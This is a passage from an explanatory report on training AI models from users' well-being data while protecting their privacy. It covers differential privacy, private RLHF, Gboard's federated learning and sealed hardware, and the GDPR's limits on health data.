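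Repeated questions are harder to protect in this way. For a yes-or-no question, a phone can use randomised response, which sends the true answer with probability $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$ and the opposite answer otherwise. At an epsilon of 1, the phone sends the true answer 73% of the time. If Anna answers weekly for twelve weeks on the same total budget, it sends the true answer only 52% of the time, barely better than chance. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for preference data. Its bound on the error of randomised response gets worse as each user contributes more preferences, although more data would normally help.

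### How a developer trains a model privately

Training adjusts the millions or billions of numbers that make up a model. For each example, the training software calculates a gradient, a list of the changes to those numbers that would make the model fit the example better. A user's unusual history can have a large gradient and leave a recognisable trace in the finished model.

To prevent this at the level of users, the software picks a random group of users at each step and averages the gradients from each user's own records. It shrinks any average that is longer than a fixed limit $C$, a step known as clipping. Then it adds everyone's results together, adds noise and updates the model. In the version that Chua and colleagues use, the update for $n$ users is

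$$\tilde g = \frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{g_i}{\max(1,\ \|g_i\|/C)} + \mathcal{N}(0,\ \sigma^2 C^2 I)\right)$$

Here $g_i$ is the average gradient for user $i$, $\|g_i\|$ is its length and $\sigma$ sets the amount of noise. If Anna's gradient has length 5 and the limit is 1, the software shrinks it to a fifth. The same limit applies whether she has had 30 conversations or 300, and the noise is large enough to help hide a contribution of that size. An accounting program adds up the privacy loss over all the steps. Choosing users at random lowers the total, because most steps don't involve Anna.

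Using a finished model does not consume any more of the privacy budget, but training another model on the same histories does. A developer that released four versions a year, each with an epsilon of 2, would reach a total epsilon of 8 by simple composition. Since assistants change often, a privacy guarantee for one version means little unless the developer also limits each person's total across versions.

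None of this helps personalise an assistant. As with monitoring, the software needs Anna's exact history, and the noise would hide what is specific to her.

### What private training has cost so far

In *Privately Aligning Language Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Inan and colleagues (2023) were the first to apply differential privacy to the whole RLHF process. They trained models from GPT-2, a family of small language models from 2019, to summarise Reddit posts the way people preferred. They split the data into three separate sets, one each for learning to summarise, training the reward model and training the final model, and added noise at all three stages. They assumed that each person contributed to only one set, so they did not have to sum the three epsilons.

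The largest model's average reward rose from −0.06 before training to 1.06 with an epsilon of 4, compared with 1.49 without privacy. Privacy reduced the smallest model's reward much more, from 1.53 to 0.68. The largest model did best at an epsilon of 2, although a higher epsilon should improve results, and Wu and colleagues say they would need to tune the training more thoroughly to understand why. They set delta at $1/n$, but say that a smaller delta would raise epsilon only slightly. Their experiment showed that private RLHF was possible, but it protected single records in a task far less personal than Anna's.

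User-level protection reduces model quality more. Chua and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts new text better. After training on up to ten emails per sender, their small GPT-2 model had a perplexity of 19.5 without privacy protection, 28.5 with an epsilon of 8 and 35.2 with an epsilon of 1. At the strictest setting, the model did slightly better with five emails per sender than with ten, because the harm from the added noise outweighed the benefit of the extra emails. A developer that has to protect each user's whole history might similarly gain little from training on a long one.

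Better methods can recover some of the loss. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy* reports that selecting users at random works significantly better than selecting examples at random when the developer needs strong privacy or has a lot of computing power.

Zhang and colleagues applied user-level protection to RLHF. In one experiment, they trained Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters, to summarise Reddit posts using 50 preferences from each of 1,800 users. With an epsilon of 8, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's summaries to the original model's 63% of the time. With an epsilon of 3, it preferred them only 39% of the time, so private training had made the model worse. The method protected only people's choices, because the researchers treated the posts and summaries as public.

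The experiment also had only 1,800 users. Noise matters less when more people contribute to each update, so a company with a million participants should do better. None of the published results covered here shows how much better it would do on long, intimate histories.

### VaultGemma and the cost of protecting all the training text

Google has also trained a language model with differential privacy from the start. In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) describe a one-billion-parameter model with a guarantee of epsilon 2 and a delta of about one in nine billion. They trained it for 100,000 updates on 2,048 of Google's specialised chips, using about 518,000 text sequences per update to limit the effect of the noise. Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain in Google's announcement that the noise also makes training less stable.

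VaultGemma scored 11% on a trivia test, compared with 40% for Google's ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size. On an easy science test, the scores were 52% and 71%. Sinha and colleagues compare VaultGemma with ordinary models from about five years earlier. VaultGemma also gets more facts wrong when it writes freely. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), its average factual accuracy on science topics was 39.5%, against 50.4% for Gemma 3. Some of these gaps may come from Gemma 3's newer design and training recipe rather than from differential privacy.

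The guarantee covers each sequence of 1,024 tokens (pieces of words), probably less than a thousand words of English, rather than each person. Some documents appeared in the training data up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy separately. By the simplest rule, the epsilon for text that appeared seven times would be 14 instead of 2. Someone who wrote many documents would have even weaker protection.

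Sinha and colleagues gave the model the beginnings of about a million training passages and found no case in which it reproduced the rest, even approximately. Every ordinary Gemma model they tested had memorised some text. But Diwan, Wang and Alabi argue in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* that this test probably missed the passages a model is most likely to memorise.

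A developer with a well-being objective could start with an ordinary model and add noise only when training on outcome data, which would preserve most of the model's general knowledge. Sinha and colleagues warn that this can create a false sense of security, because later private training does not erase what the model memorised earlier. If a provider had already trained the assistant on Anna's chats without noise, adding noise when training on her well-being record would not protect those chats.

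### Hiding a choice or hiding the conversation

The best recent results come from protecting less of the data. Jiang and colleagues studied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains an assistant on pairs of replies without a separate reward model, and hid only which reply a person preferred. Switching that preference would change the gradient along just one direction, which depends only on the text of the prompt and the two replies, so adding randomness in that direction is enough to hide the preference. With an epsilon of 1, each example pushes the model towards the person's real choice 73% of the time and away from it the other 27%, and the pushes are sized so that their average is correct.

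Protecting only the preferences reduces accuracy very little. On conversations that Anthropic had collected to train helpful and harmless assistants, a model with three billion parameters identified the preferred reply 63.6% of the time with an epsilon of 1 and 64.8% without privacy. The method also worked on a model with 32 billion parameters. When Jiang and colleagues used the standard method to protect the whole record, including the prompt and replies, the smaller model was right only 55% of the time, even with an epsilon of 16, and training took six times as long.

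Hiding only the user's choice between two replies makes sense when the prompts come from a public collection. It would be nearly useless for Anna, whose messages reveal far more than that choice. In *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, Cho and Sun (2026) give the example of an invented user, a 35-year-old software engineer in the San Francisco Bay Area who asks about treatment for early-onset Parkinson's disease. The message contains no name, but the details together could identify the person.

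Cho and Sun protect the whole record by adding noise only when training the reward model. They train just a small final layer of that model, so the noise disturbs far fewer numbers. With 32,000 training pairs from the same Anthropic collection, their reward model identified the preferred reply 58.9% of the time with an epsilon of 0.5 and 59.7% with an epsilon of 2. Methods that added noise to the assistant's own training reached only 52% to 53%, where guessing would give 50%. The comparison isn't exact, because the researchers had to score the two kinds of model differently. The small final layer limits how much the reward model can learn, which may explain why raising epsilon barely helped.

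This design suits a well-being objective better than the others. A developer could train a value model privately on volunteers' histories, then use it to score the assistant's replies to simulated users or public prompts. Training the assistant on those scores would use no more of the volunteers' privacy budget. If the developer used ordinary users' prompts for scoring, it would have to protect those too.

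*Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung, 2026) shows that an assistant can also learn directly from private prompts when a program can check its answers. The model writes several answers to each problem, and the training software combines them into one gradient before clipping it, so extra answers don't weaken the privacy guarantee. With an epsilon of 8, private training kept 85% to 90% of the improvement from ordinary training on two sets of mathematics problems, but only 45% on common-sense questions, where there was more left to learn.

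Outcomes in Anna's life can't be checked against an answer key. The privacy guarantee also covers only one problem at a time, and Zhao and colleagues note that protecting a person gets harder as that person contributes more problems. For well-being training, a developer would need to protect each user's months of conversations and later scores together. None of these experiments has done that, so private training on outcome data still needs research, though developers can already use private averages.

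### What the guarantee leaves open

Unless people's own devices add the noise, the company still holds the raw data. Chua and colleagues let the developer inspect every user's records to decide which ones to train on. Someone who steals the database, or a court that orders the company to hand it over, gets Anna's exact words whatever the model's epsilon is. The developer could delete the histories after training, but it could not then correct a mistake or train the next version on them.

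Private models also learn least about unusual people. If 1% of the 6,280 people in an evaluation, or 63 people, react badly to a new version, a developer could fail to notice the harm. With an epsilon of 1, the privacy noise is trivial in the average for the whole group, but in an average for those 63 it has a standard deviation of 0.22 points, nearly as large as the sampling error of 0.25.

Training has the same problem. If only a few people show a pattern, clipping limits how much each person's data can change the model, and the noise may hide what effect remains. In their theoretical analysis, Cho and Sun show that a private method can't respond strongly to rare examples, even when they contain the information it needs. Zhang and colleagues' method tends to drop users whose gradients differ from most people's, because this lets it add less noise. That is reasonable for summarising Reddit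 posts, but with a well-being objective it could remove the few people who are becoming dependent on the assistant, whom a developer most needs to learn about. To recruit more of them, the developer would first have to identify them.

Differential privacy doesn't stop a company from using what it learns about people in general. When Jiang and colleagues tested whether their models had memorised people's preferences, they subtracted whatever an attacker could have guessed from general patterns. By this measure, ordinary training gave the attacker an advantage of 7 to 10 percentage points, and training with differential privacy gave less than one. Subtracting the general patterns is the right way to measure memorisation, but using those patterns can also harm people.

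A company could use such a pattern to sell Anna a subscription on her worst Sundays, whether or not her own data helped train the model. To be protected from this, she would need a rule about what the company may use the model for, because an epsilon of 0.1 would not prevent it.

Public claims about privacy budgets are also easy to misread. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and Lefkovitz, 2025), published by the US standards agency NIST for people who have to judge such claims, describes common pitfalls in putting the mathematics into practice. A developer that advertises an epsilon of 2 should at least state whether that figure applies to each conversation or each person, and whether the budget resets with each new version of the assistant.

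## Gboard: training on phones with federated learning

Differential privacy limits what a finished model reveals about Anna, but the company that trains the model usually still holds her data. Google has tried to avoid this with Gboard, its phone keyboard, which suggests the next word as people type. Gboard was one of the first products to use federated learning, in which phones do the training and send back only changes to the model. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023) describes how Google later added secure aggregation, which hides each phone's contribution, and differential privacy.

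### One round of training

The usual method, federated averaging, repeats the same round many times. Google's server sends the current model to a group of phones. Each phone trains its copy on text its owner has typed, then sends back the difference between the trained copy and the original, which is its update. The server averages the updates and adds the result to the shared model. In its simplest form, with $m$ phones and an update $\Delta_i$ from phone $i$, the new model is

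$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Delta_i$$

For example, if one of the model's numbers is 0.50 and three phones send changes of +0.06, −0.02 and +0.02, the average is +0.02 and the new value is 0.52. A phone takes part only while it is charging and on a connection without data charges, so most people never notice.

### Why an update can give away the text

The phone calculates an update from the sentences a user types, so an attacker can work backwards to the text even though the update contains no sentences. *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (Zhu, Liu and Han, 2019) showed how to reconstruct private images and text from the gradients that participants share. Attacks of this kind typically start with a guess at the data, calculate the gradient it would produce, and adjust the guess until that gradient matches the shared one. *Two Models are Better than One* (Suliman and Leith,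 2022) attacked Gboard's next-word model and recovered the words people had typed, and their order, with high accuracy.

The label can be easier to recover than the text, as Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen (2020), in *iDLG*, show for a common kind of classifier. Suppose a model on Anna's phone predicts which of five mood categories she will choose in April. For each category $k$, part of the gradient is

$$g_k = p_k - y_k$$

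where $p_k$ is the predicted probability and $y_k$ is 1 for the category she chose and 0 for the others. If the model predicted 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10%, and Anna chose the second category, the five values are 0.1, −0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The only negative number marks her answer. A keyboard update mixes the effects of many typed words, but an update from Anna's phone might contain a single mood report, with nothing to hide it.

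These attacks work less well outside the laboratory. In *SoK*, Du, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested leading attacks in many settings and found that they have inherent limits when devices train as they do in practice. This is somewhat reassuring for people who use a keyboard, but less so for someone whose phone contributes one label.

Secure aggregation stops the server from seeing any single update. Suppose Anna's phone has to send the number 4 and Ben's has to send 7. The phones first agree on a secret random number, say 50. Anna's phone adds it and sends 54, while Ben's subtracts it and sends −43. The server can't work out the 4 or the 7 from what it receives, but it can add 54 and −43 to get 11, the sum of the original numbers. In a real round, each phone does this with many others and for every number in its update.

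The sum of the updates can also leak private data. Participants receive each new version of the model, so they can compare it with the last one and work out the combined update. In *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (2026), a participant who follows all the rules reconstructs other participants' text in this way. Combining updates from thousands of phones makes this harder, but secure aggregation doesn't limit how much the total reveals, so Google needed to add noise.

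### More than twenty models with formal guarantees

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* that Google had trained and released more than twenty Gboard language models with differential privacy by 2023. At least 6,500 phones took part in each training round. Each phone clipped its update to a maximum size, and the server added noise to the sum of the updates. The privacy guarantee covers everything a device contributes, so for someone with one phone, it covers everything they typed.

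Google used a method whose privacy guarantee depends on how often a phone takes part and how many rounds pass in between. A timer kept each phone from rejoining for two to six days. Google couldn't keep the privacy budget small by choosing phones at random for each round, because it can't control when they are charging.

Xu and colleagues measure the privacy budget in zCDP, an alternative to epsilon for which smaller values also mean stronger privacy. Their models have zCDP values from about 0.2 to 2. For seven of the models they also report an epsilon, between 5.1 and 9.6, at a delta of one in ten billion. By the worst-case formula, epsilons that large guarantee little privacy.

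Models for languages with more users had stronger privacy guarantees. An American English model drew on about 15 million devices and had a zCDP of 0.25 (lower is more private), while the European Portuguese model drew on 830,000 devices and had a zCDP of 1.86. In American English, Brazilian Portuguese and Indian English, the private models suggested words about as well as the ordinary neural networks they replaced. Google then required differential privacy for all future Gboard language models. It used secure aggregation for only two of the private models, partly because it slowed training.

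The models were also tiny, with 2.4 to 6.4 million parameters. VaultGemma has a billion, more than 150 times as many as the largest of them.

### Moving the training into sealed hardware

Eichner, Ramage and colleagues (2024) point out in *Confidential Federated Computations* that unless each phone adds a great deal of noise itself, people have to trust the company to add it correctly on the server. The arrangement was also slow and uneven. When Google trained a Japanese model over 38 days, only 8.5 million of 35.5 million available phones contributed, and phones available more often were more likely to be chosen.

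Google has since moved the training off the phones. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which each phone encrypts its training text and uploads it once. Google's servers process the text inside trusted execution environments, sealed areas that encrypt their memory and can prove which program they are running. A separate key service, also in sealed hardware, releases the decryption keys only to programs that Google has listed in a public log. The phone checks the log before uploading, and outsiders can read the programs to see whether they add the promised noise.

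For the Japanese model, the new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them. An English model needed a third of the privacy budget of the one already in use and trained in three weeks instead of two months. People typed just as fast with it.

Raw text now leaves the phone, which federated learning was originally meant to prevent. Google redefined the term in 2024 to mean that people control what happens to their data, rather than that the computing takes place on their phones. This is a reasonable trade if the seal holds, since a public list of permitted programs lets people check more than they could before.

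It is uncertain whether this guarantee holds. In *Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks*, Bell-Clark, Cheu and colleagues (2026) found ways for a Google insider to get round it without decrypting anything. In one example, the insider fills a batch with fake uploads and one real person's upload. An encrypted message between two servers is 190 bytes long if that person used an app on Android and 217 bytes if they used it on an iPhone. Google now pads such messages with a random number of extra bytes. Bell-Clark and colleagues propose a defence against a similar leak through memory use, but leave other leaks, such as the timing of messages, to future research.

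Because researchers keep finding such flaws, Google has also combined the hardware with a new form of secure aggregation. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) describes a design in which a phone sends a single message and no longer has to stay online for several exchanges. The servers never decrypt any one person's data, even inside the sealed area. So far the method only adds up values, so it could produce an average well-being score but not train a language model.

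### What changes when the label is a well-being report

Next-word prediction suits this kind of training unusually well. Whatever Anna types next is the correct answer, so her phone collects thousands of labels without any extra effort from her, each within seconds of the prediction. A well-being report, by contrast, takes effort and comes three months later.

In the original design, Anna's phone would have to keep all of the conversations until then. If she replaced the phone in the second month, the record would probably be lost. Local storage also protects her from Google better than from people at home. The conversations are about whether her partner still loves her, and he is much more likely to get into her phone than into a data centre.

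With sealed hardware, the phone could upload each conversation as it happened. But the decryption keys expire on purpose, after 30 days in the example Daly and colleagues give. Anna's January conversations would be unreadable by the time she answered in April, unless the developer let the keys last for months and accepted a longer period of risk.

The system would also have to join her answer to her conversations. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google already uses sealed hardware to study transcripts from its Recorder app. A language model reads each transcript inside the sealed area, and only noisy totals for each topic come out. When the paper was written, the system treated every upload as if it came from a different person, but the team planned to add an identifier to the encrypted part of each upload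 so that the sealed program could link one person's uploads. This could be the system's most useful feature for a well-being objective, because no employee would see the linked record.

A more basic difference is that a keyboard model runs on the phone, while large assistants run on the provider's servers. The provider already has every word Anna wrote to the assistant before any federated training begins, so training on her phone can keep only her answer in April private.

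However, Apple, Google and Meta now run some AI features on sealed servers. TechInformed's *Google launches Private AI Compute for cloud Gemini* lists Google's first uses as suggestions on Pixel phones and summaries of recordings, which are much narrower than an assistant people confide in. If a provider ran its whole assistant this way and kept the history on the user's device, training it for long-term well-being could be roughly as private as training Gboard.

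### From a million volunteers to one round

Suppose a million people opt in, one in five answers the questionnaire after three months, and nine in ten of those still have the conversations on their phones. Some of those phones will never finish the training. In Google's Japanese example, the old system offered training to about 15 million phones, and 8.5 million (57%) completed it at least once.

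| Stage | Phones |
| --- | --- |
| Owner opted in | 1,000,000 |
| Owner answered after three months | 200,000 |
| Phone still holds the conversations | 180,000 |
| Phone completes training at least once | 102,000 |
| Phones in one round the size of Gboard's | 6,500 |

The developer would run out of new phones after 16 rounds. If training took 3,000 rounds, as it did for the Japanese model, each phone would have to take part about 190 times. Xu and colleagues already consider strong privacy guarantees difficult for a language with a million users, where each phone would take part about 20 times.

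Smaller rounds would help with this. With 100 phones in a round instead of 6,500, each phone would take part only about three times. But the same total noise would be divided among fewer phones, making it 65 times as large in the average. The developer could also start from a value model it had already trained on paid volunteers. Xu and colleagues saved about 1,000 rounds by first training a model on public web pages.

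With sealed hardware, most of the phones that fail to finish training would still contribute data, because uploading a file is much less work than training. The developer would still have only 180,000 records. Google's English model used 11.8 million, so that no phone's data entered more than three of the 5,000 training rounds. To match that, the developer would need about 66 million people to opt in.

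None of this makes the outcome data more informative, so the experiment on reassurance would still need 628,000 answers per version.

Evaluation is far easier. A million volunteers would provide 200,000 answers, many times the 12,560 needed to compare two versions, and secure aggregation could add them up without showing the developer anyone's score. Adjusting for how people felt at the start would again halve the number of participants needed. In the earlier design, the developer had to link each person's two answers to do this. Here Anna's phone could store her first answer, subtract 0.7 times that score from her second (if the two have a correlation of 0.7), and contribute only the result. The developer would get the full statistical benefit without learning either score.

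### Learning preferences without collecting them

Researchers have begun to apply federated learning to RLHF. Phones can't train a large assistant, so in *Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) have each device train a selector, a smaller model that predicts which of two replies the device's user would prefer. The server averages the selectors into one, uses it to choose between pairs of replies from the large model, and trains the large model on those choices.

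In a test on summarising Reddit posts, a two-billion-parameter model's summaries beat human-written ones 67% of the time before this training and 87% afterwards, as judged by another model. When the devices trained the large model directly on their users' preferences, it won only 49% of the time. The gains on general questions were small, with the best version beating GPT-4 in 4.6% of comparisons, up from 2.4%. Wu and colleagues simulated the devices, 53 in one task and 200 in the other, on data-centre graphics cards. Even their smallest selector had half a billion parameters, nearly 80 times as many as the largest Gboard model in the 2023 paper.

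A selector also averages across people who want different things. If reassurance helps Anna and harms someone else, an average model may be wrong about both of them. *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 40 simulated users in four equal groups with conflicting tastes. The shared reward model was right 50.4% of the time, no better than guessing. After ten training steps on a user's own data, it was right 93.5% of the time, while a model trained on everyone's pooled data reached 52.2% after the same ten steps. The shared model had apparently learned from the devices what distinguished the replies, and then learned from each user's data which kind that user liked.

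This is the most promising result for personalisation, but it depends on having a lot of data from each user. Kim and colleagues gave every simulated user about 1,300 labelled pairs, whereas Anna would supply four well-being scores a year. The advantage also shrank when the groups were unequal, because the shared model became biased towards the majority. To correct for this, they work out which group each user belongs to and sample the groups evenly. With a well-being objective, one group might be people becoming dependent on the assistant, so the server would be sorting users by their mental state.

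Koo, Kim and colleagues (2026) accept a similar compromise in *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences*. Each device sends the server a 256-byte summary of its user's preferences, which helps other devices learn from similar users. The raw choices stay on the device, but the summary is itself personal data because it captures what the user wants from an assistant. The method outperformed competing methods at every scale tested, but its success rate on helpfulness fell from 73% with 10 simulated users to 60% with 100, as each user had less data.

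A device can keep the personal part of a model private by storing it in an adapter, a small add-on to the larger model. LoRA, a common type of adapter, adds the product of two narrow grids of numbers to one of the model's large grids. For a 768 by 768 grid, the adapter has 12,288 numbers instead of 589,824. In *Personalized Federated Direct Preference Optimization via LoRA Adapters*, Jiang and Sarkar (2026) had devices share a common model but keep their adapters private. Their models identified preferred replies about 80% of the time, roughly the same as without the private adapters. But they had only five simulated users with 120 pairs of replies each, and they appear to have measured accuracy on the training pairs, so we can't tell how well the adapters would handle a new conversation.

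Results also depend on how the server combines contributions. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), giving more weight to groups that the model had served badly improved their results without greatly worsening everyone else's. None of these experiments used real phones or labels that took months to arrive.

### Consent, inference and purpose

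Federated learning can keep Anna's answers about her mood out of a company database, so a thief, a curious employee or a court would find much less there. This is a substantial benefit for evaluation, where the answers are nearly all the developer needs. The benefit is smaller for training if the provider still keeps the conversations on its own servers.

Federated learning does not ensure that users consent. Gboard users take part unless they opt out, which may be acceptable for predicting the next word but not for learning what makes people lonely. A consent page that says "Your answers never leave your phone" could also reassure people enough that they join without thinking about what the company will do with the finished model.

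Federated learning doesn't prevent inference either. The provider could still run the finished model on the stored chats of people who refused to take part.

Sealed hardware comes closer to limiting what the data is used for, because a program that isn't on the public list can't open it. But in the system that Cheu and colleagues describe, the list doesn't have to include the instructions given to the language model that reads each transcript. Outsiders can check that only noisy totals come out, but not whether the model was asked about the topic of a conversation or how lonely the speaker sounded. A developer with a well-being objective could publish those instructions too, though it would still need a separate rule for the trained model, which leaves the sealed hardware and can then run on any data the company holds.

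## European law: the GDPR's limits on health and other sensitive data

European law restricts what a company may do with a trained model, including running it on people who refused to take part. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, governs almost everything a company does with information about identifiable people. It also binds American companies that offer services in the European Union. Regulators can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

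Suppose Anna lives in Germany and her AI assistant asks her once a week how she has been feeling. The company links her answers to her conversations and trains the next version of the assistant on both. Like any use of personal data, this requires a stated purpose and a lawful basis. Because her answers may reveal something about her mental health, the company also needs an exception to the GDPR's general ban on processing health data.

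### Purpose, minimisation and a lawful basis

Under Article 5, a company must collect personal data for a specific purpose and may not reuse it in ways incompatible with that purpose. In 2013, the EU's data protection regulators gave "improving users' experience" as an example of a purpose that is usually too vague. "Training the assistant so that users report better well-being after three months" is much clearer, though Anna would also need to know what the company counts as well-being. If she talked to the assistant in January to get advice, the company can't decide in April to train on those conversations unless it asks her permission or shows that the new purpose is compatible with the old one, which is harder when the data is sensitive.

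Data minimisation depends on the purpose too. It rules out keeping transcripts for a simple comparison of two versions, but a company that trains on outcomes can argue that it needs linked histories. A regulator could reply that the company should use paid volunteers or train a predictor on a small panel. Since nobody has shown that such a predictor works for training an assistant, the company has a reasonable answer for now. The company would still have to delete the code that links Anna's answers to her chats once it no longer needed the link.

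Article 6 lists six lawful bases, and a private company could plausibly claim three of them here. One is a contract with the user, but the EU's Court of Justice allows this basis only for processing that is objectively indispensable to the service. The assistant can answer Anna's questions on Sunday without the company knowing how she is in April, so that knowledge is not indispensable. If she signed up for a coach that checks on her progress, the contract might cover the check-ins, but it would not cover training a model for other customers.

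The company could also claim a legitimate interest in improving its product. It would have to identify the interest, show that it needs the data, and show that users' interests don't outweigh its own. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, has issued guidance on this test (Euronews, 2024). Opinion 28/2024 accepts that developing a conversational assistant can be a legitimate interest, and tells companies to consider what users would reasonably expect. Anna may expect a company to learn from her thumbs-up, but probably not to follow her relationship for three months.

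Consent is the remaining legal basis and the safest. Opinion 28/2024 does not cover special category data, so a company that passes the legitimate-interest test still has to deal with Article 9's ban on processing such data.

### When a mood score counts as health data

Article 9 forbids companies from processing data about health, sex life, sexual orientation, religion, political opinions and a few similar matters unless an exception applies. Health data includes any information about a person's mental health that reveals their state of health. Anna's answers to a depression questionnaire clearly qualify. Whether a single rating of "4 out of 10" qualifies is debatable, but the company would link it to weeks of conversations about worry and lost sleep. Three judgments of the Court of Justice make it hard to argue that this combination falls outside the ban.

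Case C-184/20, decided in 2022, concerned a Lithuanian law that required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests. An ethics commission published parts of the declarations online. Some named the person's spouse or partner, from which a reader can often infer the person's sexual orientation. The court held that Article 9 also covers data that reveals something sensitive indirectly. Anna's conversations about her boyfriend reveal her orientation in the same way, even before she mentions her health.

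Case C-21/23, decided in October 2024, concerned a German pharmacist who sold non-prescription medicines through Amazon. The court held that the orders were health data even though it was only probable that the customers would take the medicine themselves. Its adviser, Advocate General Szpunar, had thought an order revealed too little about the buyer's health, because people also buy medicine for relatives or to keep at home. By the court's reasoning, Article 9 also covers a model's estimate of Anna's distress, even if the estimate is only probably right.

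The most important case for an AI company is C-252/21, decided in 2023, between Meta and Germany's competition authority. Meta linked people's Facebook accounts to their activity on other websites and apps, including some about sensitive subjects. The court held that the GDPR's ban on processing sensitive data applies even if the information is incorrect or the company was not trying to obtain it. It also doubted that Meta's interest in improving its product could outweigh users' rights, given how much data Meta combined and how little users expected this.

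The same judgment dealt with datasets that mix sensitive and ordinary data. If a company collects them together and can't separate them at the time of collection, one sensitive item brings the whole set under the ban. Long conversation histories are very likely to contain one. In Zaman and Hoque's audit of ChatGPT histories, symptoms and stigmatised conditions were the main content of about 5% of conversations. If each conversation had an independent 5% chance of containing such material, the chance of finding at least one among Anna's 36 conversations would be

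$$1 - 0.95^{36} \approx 0.84$$

These conversations are concentrated among certain people, so the share of users affected would be lower. But Anna's conversations are about her anxiety, which is why the company wants them.

These rulings also restrict what a company can do with a value model. If Anna refuses the well-being mode and the company runs the model on her stored chats anyway, it creates new health data about her. The company needs an exception to do that, and other people's consent doesn't provide one. European law therefore gives an opt-in mode more force than its terms alone do, but only if a regulator finds out that the company is secretly scoring people who refused.

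One fair objection to such a broad reading, made in ZTFR's *The Digital Omnibus and AI*, is that it would make large-scale AI training permanently unlawful, because anyone who collects text on that scale will also collect sensitive information. Some judges have tried to avoid this result. In May 2025, a regional court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training AI on adult users' public posts, partly because Meta was not seeking out sensitive facts about particular people. That reasoning doesn't cover a company that asks users how they feel, since it is seeking out such facts.

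### Explicit consent

Article 9 has ten exceptions, but most are meant for other situations, such as employment law, court cases and public health. Performing a contract isn't among them, so even a user who pays for a well-being coach has to consent separately to the use of her health data. The exception for medical care requires a professional bound by secrecy, so it might cover a clinic's chatbot but not a general assistant.

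The exception for protecting someone's life applies only if the person is physically or legally unable to consent, so it does not cover a suicidal user who is able to consent. When Facebook introduced software in 2017 to detect posts by people at risk of suicide, it left out the EU. A company that wants to monitor European users for signs of crisis must get their consent first or find a national law that allows it.

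That leaves explicit consent as the main route. Anna has to make an express statement, such as ticking a box beside a notice that the company will use her mood reports to train its models. A pre-ticked box isn't enough, and neither is a paragraph in the general terms of use like the one Facebook relied on in 2012. Her consent must also be specific, so she should be able to agree to a comparison of two versions but refuse training, or accept reminders based on her own history without contributing that history to anyone else's assistant.

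Consent must also be free, so the company can't withhold the assistant from people who refuse. The court in C-252/21 held that a dominant company can still obtain valid consent, but its power over users weighs against finding that they consented freely. People who depend on an assistant may find it especially hard to refuse, which is one reason to use the dynamic consent discussed earlier. The company also needs a parent's permission for children below an age that each country sets between 13 and 16. A teenager who confides in an assistant about trouble at home is unlikely to ask for that permission.

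Anna's partner is a harder case because she can't consent for him. If she writes that he has stopped taking his antidepressants, the company holds his health data too. The GDPR's exemption for personal activities lets Anna write this, but it doesn't cover a company that trains on it. The company could ask her to remove such passages, as Zhang and colleagues did in their study of Character.AI users, though most people would miss some. It would be better for software on her phone to reduce each conversation to a few markers, such as how often the assistant reassured her, and send only those. However, this would also discard much of the detail a value model needs.

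### The research exception and its safeguards

A company can process sensitive data without consent for scientific research or statistics, but only if EU or national law permits it and sets safeguards, so the rules vary between countries. German law permits this processing if the data is necessary for the research and the researcher's interests substantially outweigh those of the people concerned. A company would find it hard to show this for Anna's chats about her relationship without asking her.

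Article 89 also requires researchers to take technical and organisational measures to enforce minimisation, such as replacing names with codes. If they can reach their result with data that doesn't identify anyone, they must do so. The sampling scheme described earlier, which merges each mood answer into a running total and then erases the answer, comes close to meeting this rule. A research team that kept every answer in case it became useful would have trouble complying.

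Whether a company's own project counts as research is less clear. The GDPR's preamble gives research a broad meaning that includes privately funded work and technological development. The European Commission has proposed writing a broad definition into the law, but according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, national governments removed it from an early draft in 2026. Their compromise draft of 21 May, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), has a narrower definition, under which research must be autonomous, aim to add to society's knowledge and produce verifiable, transparent results. Research may still serve commercial interests, but a company's declaration isn't enough to establish that its project qualifies.

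OpenAI's trial with MIT, which had outside researchers and published findings, might satisfy such a definition. Training the next version of a commercial assistant probably would not, because its main result is a product. The likely routes for the three uses of outcome data are therefore different:

| Use | Most plausible route | Main legal difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluating two versions | Explicit consent, or the research exception for an independent study | Showing that the study needs anything beyond a version number and a score |
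| Training an assistant | Explicit consent | Other people's data in the chats, and users who later withdraw |
| Personalising for one user | Explicit consent | Keeping consent free as the user comes to depend on the assistant |

The preamble also limits the exception for statistics. Researchers may publish an average, but they should not use the results or the underlying data to make decisions about a particular person. A company that relied on this exception to build a value model could not also rely on it to score Anna with the model.

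### The impact assessment

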